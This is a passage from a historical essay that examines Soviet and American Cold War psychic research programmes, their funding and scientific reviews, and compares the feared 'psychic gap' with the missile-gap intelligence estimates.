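The reaction to the exposé fits this explanation. Soviet publications on parapsychology rose until the middle of the 1960s, whereas the research should have declined after 1963 if fear of the Americans had been the programme's main support. Publications fell from about 1968, when officials began to attack the subject on ideological grounds. One Soviet publicist wrote, "If there is telepathy there is soul, if there is soul there is religion." In both countries, the people doing the work had their own reasons to continue, and the CIA had also carried on with its drug research after learning that the communists had no secret drug.

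### Rabbits seven kilometres apart

Between 1965 and 1967, a group led by V. P. Perov tested whether one rabbit could sense what was happening to another. They implanted electrodes in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control basic drives such as hunger. They kept two groups of rabbits 7 kilometres apart, stimulated one group with 1.5 to 2.5 volts and watched the other group's behaviour. They ran 535 cycles in 36 series. Perov reported that the animals' responses matched in "well over a half" of the cycles, and that this was very unlikely to be chance.

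Kernbach does not report the number of matches or define a match. If chance alone produced a match half the time, even a modest excess would be impressive over so many cycles, since 300 or more matches would occur by luck in fewer than one in 300 such experiments. But nothing he reports shows that half is the right figure, and a restless rabbit that moves in most cycles will match most of the stimuli.

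To measure the chance rate, Perov's group would have needed cycles without a stimulus, placed at random among the others, and observers who did not know which were which. Kernbach mentions neither precaution. He also does not say whether the experimenters followed a timetable. If they did, rabbits in both places might have grown active or sleepy at the same hours, and cycles within a series would not have been independent. The effective sample might then have been closer to 36 than to 535. Soviet scientists understood that such tests need strict rules. *A Telepathetic Experiment* (Bongard and Smirnov, 1977), which the US Air Force translated, is about those rules.

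Kernbach repeats a claim that the navy used Perov's rabbits to communicate with submarines. Van Dyke and Juncosa heard, but could not verify, a more gruesome version in which experimenters killed newborn rabbits at sea while recording their mother's brain activity on shore. Kirill Leontovich, who worked at a secret Moscow laboratory called Box No. 241, told a newspaper in 1999 that all its telepathy tests on people and animals had failed. The Defence Ministry and the KGB, the Soviet security service, oversaw those tests. Kuchinov warns that some of Leontovich's details are hard to believe, such as his claim that anyone could come in and watch, but Leontovich had no obvious reason to invent a failure.

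### The generator of death

The Czechoslovak psychologist Zdeněk Rejdák proposed the word "psychotronics" in 1967 as the name for a materialist science of telepathy and moving objects by thought. Soviet researchers liked it because it sounded less mystical than "parapsychology".

Rejdák's most famous exhibits were the metal "generators" of Robert Pavlita, a design engineer at a textile factory, who claimed that they stored human energy. In 1972 the Czechoslovak Interior Ministry asked the Soviet Union to help find out how the generators worked. Alexander Kitaigorodsky, a scientist, and Yuri Azarov, a KGB officer, filmed Pavlita's demonstrations and reproduced them. They concluded that static electricity explained most of his 30 experiments. Their copy of one device, the "generator of death", killed flies faster than Pavlita's did, usually within 20 seconds.

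In Kernbach's version, Kitaigorodsky wrote sceptical reports while the KGB man became very interested in the devices. In Azarov's own account, which Kuchinov quotes, the two men agreed, although Azarov admits that each had secretly hoped to see something supernatural. Azarov's version deserves more weight because he was there.

Their findings had little effect on the movement, which held its first international conference in Czechoslovakia in 1973. That year four leading Soviet psychologists also published a report on parapsychology, after Pyotr Demichev, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee, ordered an inquiry. V. P. Zinchenko, a member of the inquiry, later summed up its main point as "The phenomenon exists." Ebon emphasises another conclusion, that professional psychologists should take the research away from self-styled parapsychologists.

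The authorities continued to alternate between suppressing and supporting the research. In 1974 they sent Eduard Naumov, a prominent organiser, to a labour camp for a year. In 1975 they quietly closed a Moscow laboratory known for long-distance telepathy experiments, then revived it three years later, apparently under tighter military and secret-service control. Their treatment of their own specialists suggests that the government probably wasn't racing to catch up with the Americans.

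Soviet engineers also studied how radio waves and microwaves affect the body, a subject that has since become ordinary science. In 1973 a military unit in Novosibirsk built a device called Radioson ("radio sleep"). Kernbach repeats a calculation that it could put about a hundred square kilometres of a city to sleep. One of its inventors gave a more modest account in a 1991 newspaper interview, included in FBIS's *Program Examines Psychological Control Experiments in USSR* (1992), a US government collection of translated press reports. He said they had tested it successfully on themselves and on volunteer soldiers, but even so they could not get a crash programme. The state inventions committee put off considering their claim, and specialists at a military institute listened with interest and then did nothing.

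### Decrees and torsion fields

In the 1980s the leadership became more involved, partly because of a Georgian healer, Dzhuna Davitashvili, who reportedly treated the ailing Leonid Brezhnev. Officials asked the Academy of Sciences to investigate people like her, and the physicist Eduard Godik helped set up a laboratory. His staff mostly measured the heat, sound and electrical fields of ordinary bodies. Godik later wrote that he saw a chance to satisfy his curiosity about life "at state expense" and to end idle talk about biological fields. Neither he nor Brezhnev needed an American threat as a reason to support the work.

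Kernbach describes a secret decree on the "management of living objects, including human", which the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued on 27 January 1986. No public copy exists, and several of his references are websites. Some independent support comes from Yevgeny Aleksandrov, a physicist who opposed the research. In 1991 he told the science committee of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that the defence agencies and the KGB had been funding scattered projects, and that a Council of Ministers document had brought them together in 1986.

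A later decree, dated 22 December 1989, is better documented. In it, the State Committee for Science and Technology set up a Centre for Unconventional Technologies under Anatoly Akimov, a communications engineer who claimed to have built generators of "spinor" or "torsion" fields. The fields supposedly carried messages through any material without weakening, but most physicists dismissed them as pseudoscience. The annex to the decree lists communication, very pure materials, earthquake prediction, the cleaning of polluted environments and the assessment of people's physical condition. It does not mention mind control. However, according to the FBIS collection, one of the centre's reports described research into the effects of torsion radiation on troops and civilians, and into protecting them from it.

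Akimov said he had begun with research connected to the Nautilus experiment, in a classified laboratory descended from Box No. 241. If so, the hoax was still influencing Soviet science about thirty years later. But Akimov may have liked the story because it gave his project a long official history.

On 26 June 1991 the State Committee turned his centre into a larger body called Vent and put it in charge of the programme's money. A resolution condemning the use of state funds for pseudoscience followed on 4 July. Kernbach attributes both documents to the same committee, finds this very odd, and suspects a quarrel over money. But the FBIS collection attributes the resolution to a different body, the Supreme Soviet's science committee, supported by the Academy's physicists.

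The resolution named the Defence Ministry and the KGB among the sponsors and more than twenty institutes as contractors. Aleksandrov accused state enterprises of selling fake field generators to defence agencies for large sums. If he was right, some of the programme continued because it was profitable for these enterprises. Secrecy would have helped them, since a defence agency could not easily ask outside physicists to check what it had bought.

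The research continued after the quarrel. The Soviet military had created Unit 10003 in 1989 to explore military uses of the paranormal, and Russia kept it until the end of 2003, eight years after the United States declassified its own psychic programme. By then, fear of an American lead can hardly have been the main reason for keeping it.

### Half a billion roubles

The best-known figure for Soviet spending is 500 million roubles, but accounts disagree about what it refers to. According to Kernbach, Akimov said his programme would need that amount from 1990 to 1995. The resolution of July 1991 accused ministries of having already spent half a billion. The newspaper article that reported the resolution also gave Akimov's unverified figures of 500 million roubles allocated through all channels, including 23 million through the Defence Ministry. In The Moscow Times' *Soviets Used Top-Secret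 'Psychotronic' Weapons*, the journalist Yury Vorobyovsky said the 1991 Soviet budget mentioned 500 million roubles of past security spending on "psychological warfare technology".

These could be separate sums that happened to be equal. More probably, Akimov hoped for this budget, and people repeating the figure began to describe it as money already spent. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before a plan that ran to 1995 could be completed. Kernbach dates the Defence Ministry's 23 million to about 1986–89, or roughly 6 million roubles a year. That seems more likely to be actual spending, although it too rests on Akimov's word.

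The dollar figures are even less reliable. Kernbach counts a rouble as slightly more than a dollar, close to the official rate, which greatly overstated what roubles were worth by 1990. He estimates that all the research, open and secret, cost at most $0.5–1 billion over forty years, and says he based this on published data and common sense. Press reports of a billion-dollar Soviet programme may have taken the top of his range. Ebon considered such estimates futile because probably nobody, even in the Soviet Union, knew the total. Even $1 billion would average only $25 million a year, spread over many institutes and including conventional research on the biological effects of microwaves.

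## Why did the United States pay for remote viewing for two decades?

American agencies spent about $20 million on psychic research between 1972 and 1995, a small sum compared with even the lower estimates of Soviet spending. Most of it went to remote viewing, and the surviving accounts show fairly clearly who paid and when.

Two insiders describe how the work began, and both had a stake in it. Harold Puthoff, a laser physicist at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), founded the programme and directed it until 1985. His *CIA-Initiated Remote Viewing Program at Stanford Research Institute* (1996) maintains that the results are "unequivocal evidence" of remote viewing. Kenneth Kress, the CIA's project officer, admitted many failures in *Parapsychology in Intelligence* (1977), which he wrote for the agency's classified journal. But his colleagues had judged him a "positively biased advocate"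 and given the testing to someone else, and in a separate memo he urged the agency to start a similar programme again. Where the two accounts disagree, Kress's is usually more reliable, because he wrote within a few years of the events and for readers who could check the files.

### The films and the magnetometer

The CIA had looked into extrasensory perception once before. In 1961 the head of its technical staff became curious, and his officers got a review from Stephen Abrams, who ran a parapsychology laboratory in Oxford. This work was probably MKUltra's subproject on extrasensory perception. Abrams claimed that the ability was real but that nobody understood it or could control it. The staff read his report with interest and did nothing more for a decade.

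In April 1972 Russell Targ, another laser physicist, met analysts from the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence. According to Kress, Targ said he knew people who had seen Soviet research on psychokinesis, the supposed power to affect objects by thought. The analysts obtained films of Soviet subjects apparently moving objects this way. When a CIA officer followed this up, Targ, who had just joined SRI, proposed that he and Puthoff investigate. Targ was therefore one of the people who told the CIA about the Soviet work, and he also stood to receive the money for American research in response. Leonid Vasiliev had used the false Nautilus story in much the same way in Leningrad.

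Puthoff begins his account with Ingo Swann, a New York artist who said he had taken part in successful psychic experiments. In June 1972 Puthoff took him without warning to a heavily shielded magnetometer at Stanford University. The instrument's output changed when Swann focused on it, and he then drew a reasonable likeness of its interior. Puthoff circulated a report, and within weeks two CIA officers arrived with a copy. They told him the intelligence agencies were increasingly worried about psychic research funded by the Soviet security services. They wanted a laboratory outside the universities that could look into the subject quietly.

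The accounts are broadly consistent, since the Soviet films gave the CIA a reason to worry and Swann offered something to test. However, Puthoff cites a 1978 Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) study as evidence of the Soviet effort, and that study can't show what his visitors knew in 1972.

The CIA's first payment was $874, for a few days with Swann that August. Officers hid objects in a box and asked him to describe them. He described a live moth as small, brown and irregular, like a leaf, but seemingly alive. The head of the technical staff, who had also approved the work in 1961, then authorised another $2,500, and in October the agency agreed to an eight-month study for about $50,000. Each time, officials only had to decide whether the last result was interesting enough to justify a larger sum, not whether the United States should have a psychic programme.

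### A holiday property, a crane and a guessing machine

Kress soon had doubts. One subject seemed to warm a thermometer by mental effort, and another could apparently read the contents of sealed envelopes, but neither could do the other's task or give consistent results when an experiment was repeated. Kress began to wonder if he had become involved in a fraud. In May 1973 a request to expand the work reached the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, while investigators were looking into the technical staff's part in Watergate. Kress was told that the project was too sensitive and potentially embarrassing.

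An informal test that summer revived it. A CIA officer supplied the map coordinates of a holiday property in the eastern United States. Swann and a new subject, Pat Price, each described something like a military base. That was wrong, but the officer, struck by how closely they agreed, drove to the area and found a secret government installation a few miles from the property. Price then gave the site's codename and some genuine project titles, but the wrong names for the people who worked there.

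According to SRI's final report to the CIA, which Puthoff quotes, the installation itself was the target. If Kress is right, both men missed the target and the officer found something nearby that matched their descriptions, which is a much easier test to pass. The codename is harder to explain if Price had no ordinary way of learning it.

The CIA began a larger programme in February 1974, with $149,555 for its second year of research. The programme's first attempt to collect intelligence, that July, targeted a Soviet research site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Kress decided in advance that Price would have to describe two features of the site, a tall crane and four structures like oil derricks. Price drew a crane that closely resembled the real one. After two more days he still had not mentioned the derricks, so Kress and his superior relaxed the requirement and continued.

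Kress later asked Price why he had missed the derricks. Price closed his eyes and said they were no longer there. New reconnaissance pictures still showed all four, though two were partly dismantled. Most of Price's other statements were wrong or impossible to check. According to the SRI report, the CIA's representative had run comparison experiments in which control subjects produced only chance results. Yet the CIA's research officers dismissed Price's results as lucky guesses because, they said, there had been no controls.

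The same officers quarrelled with Kress over a laboratory test. A machine moved at random among four states and a subject guessed which one it was in, so the expected score was 25 per cent. One subject scored 29 per cent over more than 2,500 trials. A score that high would occur by chance in only about one series in half a million. The research officers suspected that the machine was not random and that the subject had learned its pattern. Kress had the agency's computer staff check the data, and they found no sign of a pattern. On a retest the subject scored over 28 per cent. The officers replied that there must be some other flaw and that it wasn't worth finding.

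This was more reasonable than it sounds. Someone who puts the odds against extrasensory perception at a billion to one should still think an overlooked error is the more likely explanation after a result like this. But given such odds, no score the laboratory could realistically produce would settle the matter, and people who started out thinking extrasensory perception was less unlikely could look at the same figures and want to continue the research.

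Price's last tests impressed the CIA's operations staff more. He correctly located the code rooms in two foreign embassies whose layouts the agency knew, although much else he said was vague or wrong. He also described a guerrilla training site in Libya, and new reconnaissance confirmed some of what he said. The Libya desk sent him more questions, but he died of a heart attack a few days later, in 1975.

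By then the CIA had stopped paying for research at SRI. Its research officers considered the work unproductive or even incompetent, and the technical staff decided that research fell outside their job. Puthoff blames pressure from the congressional committees investigating the agency. Kress also cites the investigations, along with fear of ridicule. The agency had spent little and found nothing it could rely on. If it had been the only possible sponsor, the programme would probably have ended there.

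### Other sponsors

Several other agencies had heard about the results. Staff at the Pentagon's advanced research agency were hostile to Kress and the SRI physicists, although a group there later ran some modest tests. The Navy paid for a replication, then withdrew because it worried the work looked like "mind warfare". Army officials were curious because some soldiers who led patrols in Vietnam had been unusually good at avoiding booby traps. The Air Force's foreign technology division took over much of the funding in the late 1970s.

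Major General Ed Thompson, who headed Army intelligence from 1977 to 1981, was impressed by briefings from SRI and set up what he called a "small, in-house, low-cost effort". The DIA later took over the Army's unit. The programme was called Grill Flame, then Center Lane, then Sun Streak and, from January 1991, Star Gate. The main research contract moved that year from SRI to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC).

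DIA's *Senate Armed Services Committee Congressionally Directed Action*, a reply to questions from Congress, lists most of the funding. The table adds the CIA payments that Kress and Puthoff report.

| Years | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–75 | CIA | $0.2 million |
| 1977–81 | Army | $1.6 million |
| 1980–84 | Listed by DIA without a named sponsor | $2.9 million |
| 1986–89 | Army Surgeon General | $6.4 million |
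| 1991–92 | Additions by Congress | $4.0 million |
| 1993–95 | DIA | $1.6 million |

If none of these sums overlap, they total about $16.7 million, excluding whatever the Air Force and Navy paid and the ten staff posts that DIA kept throughout. The usual figure of $20 million over twenty years, given in UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence*, is therefore about right. It is not exact, because DIA's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence FY 1995 GDIP Budget* (1994) lists no money for 1993 and 1994, for which the other reply lists $1.1 million.

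The programme's most expensive year was 1987, at $2.3 million. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost in an average year. Notes from a CIA meeting in the programme's last years mention three remote viewers, working at Fort Meade in Maryland.

### Friends in Congress

DIA's accounts show no research money for 1990, but Congress added $2 million in each of the next two years. Federation of American Scientists' *STAR GATE [Controlled Remote Viewing]* names Senator Claiborne Pell and Representative Charles Rose as the members who kept the programme going, because they were convinced that it worked. Rose had chaired a subcommittee that became concerned about remote viewing because, according to MuckRock's *Senate worried CIA's psychic program was part of mind control plot*, he and his colleagues feared that it was part of the CIA's mind-control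 work.

In 1994 the Senate intelligence committee asked DIA whether it would fund Star Gate if money were not a constraint. DIA replied that it had set up an advisory board and kept the existing posts, but did not say it would fund the programme. Senators funded it anyway. In instructions reproduced in *STARGATE* (1994), a committee ordered DIA to spend $500,000 and said it was "perplexed" by the obvious reluctance of the agency's leaders.

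The same committee wanted DIA to contact people in the Russian programme and arrange open cooperation. The Soviet Union had been gone for almost three years, and collaboration with the Russians had replaced competition with Soviet psychic research as a reason to continue the American programme.

Congress also ordered a review of the past twenty years of results and told DIA to transfer the programme to the CIA. The CIA's *STARGATE (Remote Viewing Program) Briefing for SAC Staffer Dick D'Amato* (1995) records how much support remained that June. D'Amato, a Senate Appropriations Committee staffer, described Pell as a true believer who was about to retire. Senator Daniel Inouye was interested but would not intervene, William Cohen was very interested but not publicly, and John Glenn might write a letter. The CIA told D'Amato that it would abide by the findings of an outside panel.

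### How a trial worked

In the early SRI experiments, a viewer stayed in a room with an experimenter who did not know the target either. A colleague chose a place at random, perhaps a shopping centre or an airport, and a small team of senders drove there. After half an hour, the viewer spent about fifteen minutes describing and drawing whatever came to mind. The team then returned and took the viewer to see the place. After a series of trials, a judge visited each place and ranked the transcripts by how well they matched it.

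Later experiments usually replaced the places with photographs from *National Geographic*, and often had no sender. Utts (1996) explains the scoring in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*. A judge gets the viewer's description and five pictures, one of which is the target. The judge, who doesn't know which picture is the target, ranks them from 1 for the best match to 5 for the worst. The score is the target's rank.

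Suppose the pictures show a waterfall, a bridge, a desert, a market and a harbour, and a computer has picked the harbour. The viewer draws wavy lines and mentions a feeling of spray. The judge ranks the waterfall first and the harbour second, so the score is 2. Since the computer could have picked any of the five, a worthless description has a one-in-five chance of each score, and such descriptions should average 3 over many trials.

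Now suppose that ten trials give scores of 1, 2, 1, 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 2 and 4, an average of 2.5. Researchers measure the size of the effect with the formula

effect size = (3 − average rank) ÷ √2,

where √2 is the standard deviation of a single score under chance. Here it comes to 0.35, between what social scientists call a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). An average this good would happen by luck in about one set of ten trials in six, so it is no evidence of anything much. The same average over a hundred trials would happen by luck about once in 4,000 times. A weak effect can therefore become statistically convincing if the laboratory runs enough trials, while any single description remains nearly useless.

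The method also gives no extra credit for detail. A near-perfect drawing of the harbour would score 1, and so would a vague one that matched the harbour only slightly better than it matched the other four pictures.

### The verdict of 1988

The Army asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to assess ways of improving human performance, including psychic ones. *Enhancing Human Performance* (National Research Council, 1988) began with SRI's most famous series, in which Price described nine places and a judge matched seven of the transcripts to the right places. Chance would produce about one match. Puthoff and Targ put the odds of getting seven correct matches by chance at about three in a million.

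These odds were wrong because they were calculated as if each match were independent. If there are only two places and two transcripts, a judge who assigns the first transcript to place A will almost certainly assign the second to place B. The chance of getting both right is then one in two, not one in four. When the parapsychologist J. E. Kennedy corrected for this, the number of SRI's first six experiments that were statistically significant fell from five to two.

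Showing the viewer each target straight after the trial was a more serious flaw. If the first target was Stanford's Hoover Tower, the viewer was unlikely to describe the tower again in the second session. A judge would then see that the second transcript fitted the tower badly and match it to another target. As the series went on, the viewer had more places to avoid, so the judge could rule out more targets for each new transcript.

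The committee found nine successful experiments in properly refereed publications, and eight had this flaw. In the ninth, a man who knew the targets translated the viewer's descriptions for the judges. A later version without that mistake gave a marginal result. The committee called the scientific case for remote viewing "virtually nonexistent".

Palmer, Honorton and Utts (1988) responded for the Parapsychological Association in *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology*. They objected that the committee's two main evaluators, Ray Hyman and James Alcock, were among the leaders of a group that campaigned against belief in the paranormal. They also noted that the chairman had asked a Harvard psychologist to withdraw the favourable conclusions of a paper the committee had commissioned. The committee, they added, had admitted that it had not shown a plausible alternative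 explanation for the better psychic experiments.

The complaints about fairness are serious. But the last objection is much weaker for the SRI trials, because the committee had given a detailed alternative explanation for them. The parapsychologists' point-by-point answer dealt mainly with other kinds of experiment.

The government could also treat the verdict as incomplete. The American Institutes for Research's *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995) points out that the council had reviewed only unclassified remote-viewing research. Newer experiments under secret contracts were meant to fix the faults it had found, so the government could always point to work that the critics hadn't seen.

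### The review of 1995

For its own review, the CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, whose president, David Goslin, had overseen the 1988 National Research Council study. The panel included two outside experts, Hyman and the statistician Jessica Utts, who were chosen because they disagreed. Utts had co-written the parapsychologists' reply and had worked on the SRI project in 1987–88.

Utts argued that psychic ability was well established by the standards of any other science. She compared it to hitting in baseball, where nobody can hit on demand but a good batter's average is fairly steady over a long season. She said the SRI and SAIC averages were too far from chance to be luck, and that laboratories elsewhere had reported effects of similar size. She thought more experiments to prove the effect would be a waste of money and that researchers should find out how it worked.

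She also gave weight to striking single cases. One viewer, who allegedly knew only that the target was a technical site in the United States, described a microwave generator, including the angle of its beam. The programme's director later scored the description as 80 per cent accurate. But he knew the answer when he scored it, and without decoy targets we can't work out how often a guess would do as well.

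Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, conceded that the ten SAIC experiments had none of the obvious faults of the early SRI work and that their results were too large and consistent to be statistical flukes. He did not agree that this showed psychic ability, because the experiments came from one research group and secrecy had kept other laboratories from repeating them. He also noted that parapsychologists had announced conclusive evidence many times in the past century, but their successors had found it defective.

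Utts and Hyman disagreed most deeply about what counts as a replication. Utts thought similar effect sizes in different laboratories pointed to one underlying ability. Hyman thought an effect size only measured how far results departed from chance, which many things could cause. No theory of psychic perception predicted any other sign of it, so researchers could recognise the effect only by ruling out every other explanation. Hyman's argument is stronger, since unknown flaws are hard to exclude in ten experiments by one team. It does not show that the effect was false, and he didn't claim that it did.

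Mumford and colleagues, who wrote the final report, added that the experiments had used the same viewers, set of pictures and judge. Choosing targets at random should stop a judge's preferences from producing hits. But if the judge had picked up a clue, or the choice was not quite random, the same flaw could have affected every experiment. Nobody had checked whether a second judge would rank the pictures the same way.

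The panel was much less divided on intelligence work. Military organisations had given the programme more than 200 tasks since 1986. Those who received the reports said that viewers sometimes got the general background right but did not supply the concrete details needed. An analyst who wants to know what is inside a foreign building does not have five pictures to choose from, one of them certain to be correct, as a laboratory judge does. The panel advised against further use of remote viewing for intelligence, and the CIA ended the programme.

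### Why did it take so long?

The low cost made the programme easy to defend. Suppose an official in 1980 gave remote viewing one chance in a thousand of working, and thought it would be worth $10 billion if it did. The expected benefit on these invented figures is $10 million, ten times the cost of an average year. But the same reasoning would justify almost any cheap project with a large enough prize. It also doesn't tell officials when to stop unless they agree beforehand which results would lower their estimate. Kress had set his own test for Semipalatinsk, but he dropped half of it as soon as Price failed it.

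The results were also good enough to keep supporters interested. Jimmy Carter recalled that when an aircraft disappeared in Zaire during his presidency, the CIA consulted a reputed psychic, and satellite cameras found the wreck at the coordinates she gave. Such stories are memorable, and people can tell them without mentioning how often other psychics sent searchers to the wrong place. When Puthoff's team sought an evaluation of the Semipalatinsk material, one group refused because it considered the idea nonsense and another because it thought the idea might be demonic. Few people were neutral about the subject, so new evidence seldom changed anyone's mind. As late as the mid-1990s, the technical analysis that DIA gave Congress relied on data from SAIC, the contractor whose work was in question.

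Supporters could cite Soviet research to defend the program even when American viewers failed. Puthoff writes that much of the work at SRI was "threat assessment", meant to find out what an enemy could do with remote viewing rather than to create an American capability. In 1979, for example, he studied a plan to protect MX nuclear missiles by moving them secretly among many silos. He used remote-viewing data in a simulation with twenty silos to argue that an enemy could find the missiles by combining many weak guesses. By this reasoning, a psychic ability too unreliable for American spies to use might still be a threat if the Soviets had it.

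No number of failed American trials could refute the argument, because they could not prove that the Soviet Union would fail too. Officers who briefed the National Research Council in the 1980s still said that the Soviets were far ahead, and some advocates claimed that the United States therefore had no choice but to take part. Soviet officials had visited SRI by 1976 to question Puthoff and Targ about their work.

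Fear of Soviet research helped to start the programme and made it difficult to close during the Cold War. It does not explain the programme's last few years, when a handful of legislators kept funding work that DIA's leaders did not seem to want. Star Gate also had a section that assessed foreign psychic research, but Mumford and colleagues had no mandate to review it, and the CIA closed the programme without asking them whether the Soviets had been ahead.

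## Were the feared leads real?

Nobody has settled whether Soviet psychic research was ever ahead of American work. The missile gap is easier to check, because American intelligence discovered its mistake within four years. Historians can compare what analysts believed the Soviet Union had with what it actually had.

### Five hundred missiles, or four

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead. It launched Sputnik in October. In December the American intelligence agencies responded with a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment, in which they expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. According to a talking paper in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), they also thought it could have 500 between mid-1960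 and mid-1961. In 1958 they still expected the Soviet Union to go from ten missiles to 100 and perhaps 500 within a few years, but later than they had first estimated.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a formerly secret history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter. Parkinson and Potter compare the more cautious estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

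| Middle of | Joint estimate | Air Force's figure | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, gives a slightly different count of two Soviet missiles in place at the end of 1960. On either count, the first estimate of 500 was more than a hundred times too high, although the agencies had presented it only as what the Soviet Union could do.

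The Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) successfully. But the first American ICBM was ready for use in September 1959, and the first Soviet one in January 1960. Thielmann concludes that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

### How the analysts went wrong

The CIA had almost no sources inside the Soviet missile programme. Its analysts could track test flights by radar and by intercepting the missiles' radio signals, but they could not see what the factories were making or watch most of the possible launch sites.

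The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this. In February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. He also bragged that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the number was not so important: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

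The missile, which Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities, and could not stay fueled for long. CIA analysts later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. But the tests continued, and the same rocket launched Soviet satellites, so Americans saw a powerful and reliable missile that any government would presumably want in large numbers.

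The analysts did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union was making, so they estimated how many it could make. The February 1960 estimate based the low end of its range on the output of one factory and the high end on that of two. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates had told Congress in January that the new figures showed what the Soviet Union would probably do, while earlier ones had shown what it could do. But the calculation still began with factory capacity, and the forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

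Some analysts noticed that the evidence did not fit the feared lead. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviets had carried out only 25 test flights, rather than the 30 to 40 it had expected, and concluded that this was not a crash programme. Roland Inlow, a leading CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of a workforce anywhere near that size. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, which was the test range.

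But American aircraft had not photographed large parts of the country, so the estimators decided that finding no missiles did not show there were none. This was true, but the unsuccessful search should still have lowered their estimate. If there had been ten bases scattered at random, and aircraft had photographed a third of the likely territory, the chance of missing all ten would have been less than 2 per cent. Real bases would not have been scattered at random, so the true chance was probably higher, but the photographs were still some evidence against the missiles.

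The US Air Force had a financial interest in a large Soviet threat, because it operated the American bombers and most of the planned missiles. In August 1960 it forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA's director preferred 400, while the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, chose 200. Self-interest helps explain why the forecasts differed, but not why all of them were too high. Even the Army and Navy forecast more than twice the 91 launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

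Because the ICBM was so important, it was also hard to admit ignorance about it. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in a briefing note in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was fragmentary. He would have preferred to give no numbers for a less dangerous weapon, but felt he had to give them for the ICBM because it was the one threat to which the United States had no answer.

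### What the satellites settled

To show that the Soviet Union did not have hundreds of launchers, the CIA had to look almost everywhere they might be. Its spy planes could photograph only a strip of territory on each flight, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. That August, the first fully successful reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the next year, satellite pictures showed that many suspected sites were not missile bases or were still in early construction.

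Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force hardly existed. His account agreed with the photographs, and analysts did not rely on it alone. In September the outside experts met again and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 launch pads in operation. The agencies' new estimate followed within weeks. The argument was then effectively over, although the Air Force still dissented and expected the Soviets to deploy more SS-6s.

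The United States was already ahead in 1961, but it went on to build a far larger force. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 had led it to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and to spend more on science and student aid. The correction gave officials a reason to reconsider their purchases in 1962 and 1963, but by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The false gap was only one reason for this build-up. The Soviet Union was by then building better missiles in large numbers, and American planners wanted weapons that could survive a surprise attack.

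### Twenty centres and $21 million

LaMothe (1972), in *Controlled Offensive Behavior*, a report for the DIA, wrote that the Soviet Union reportedly had twenty or more centres for parapsychology, with an estimated budget of $21 million a year. That estimate is about nine times what the American remote-viewing programme spent in its most expensive year. LaMothe, an Army captain in medical intelligence, suggested that this money and an early start had given the Soviet Union superior knowledge of the subject.

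The chapter on parapsychology, also released separately as *Significance of Parapsychology in the USSR* (1972), shows how uncertain the figure was. LaMothe gave the 1967 budget there as more than 12 million roubles, or $13 million, and added that some reports put it as high as $21 million. He later left the lower figure out of his summary.

He cited three sources: the *Congressional Record* for a day in November 1971; *Psychic Discoveries Behind the Iron Curtain*, a popular book by Sheila Ostrander and Lynn Schroeder; and an unsolicited proposal from Mankind Research Unlimited, a Washington company that wanted to sell research services to the government. The proposal was dated less than four weeks before LaMothe stopped collecting material. He also relied on it for the claim that the Soviet military and the KGB were behind the research. The company might have been right, but it would benefit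 if American officials believed in a Soviet threat. The three sources may also have repeated one another, in which case they should count as one.

Some of the other evidence was even weaker. LaMothe quoted Pullman, the head of a hypnosis research centre in Dallas, who thought the Soviets were at least 25 years ahead. He predicted that before the end of the 1970s Soviet diplomats would send their spirits out of their embassies to read secret papers. LaMothe said he was not endorsing such ideas, but he recommended studying them intensively because "the stakes seem high enough". Kent had given a similar reason for estimating missile numbers, but he knew that the missiles existed.

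LaMothe was more careful in a second DIA report, *Soviet and Czechoslovakian Parapsychology Research* (Maire and LaMothe, 1975). Maire and LaMothe called Ostrander and Schroeder's book "frankly popular, sensational, and rather chaotic", although LaMothe had used it as a source for the budget three years earlier. They thought Soviet officials had disliked the book because it might make scientists elsewhere regard the Soviet Union as the champion of parapsychology, the same reputation that worried the Americans.

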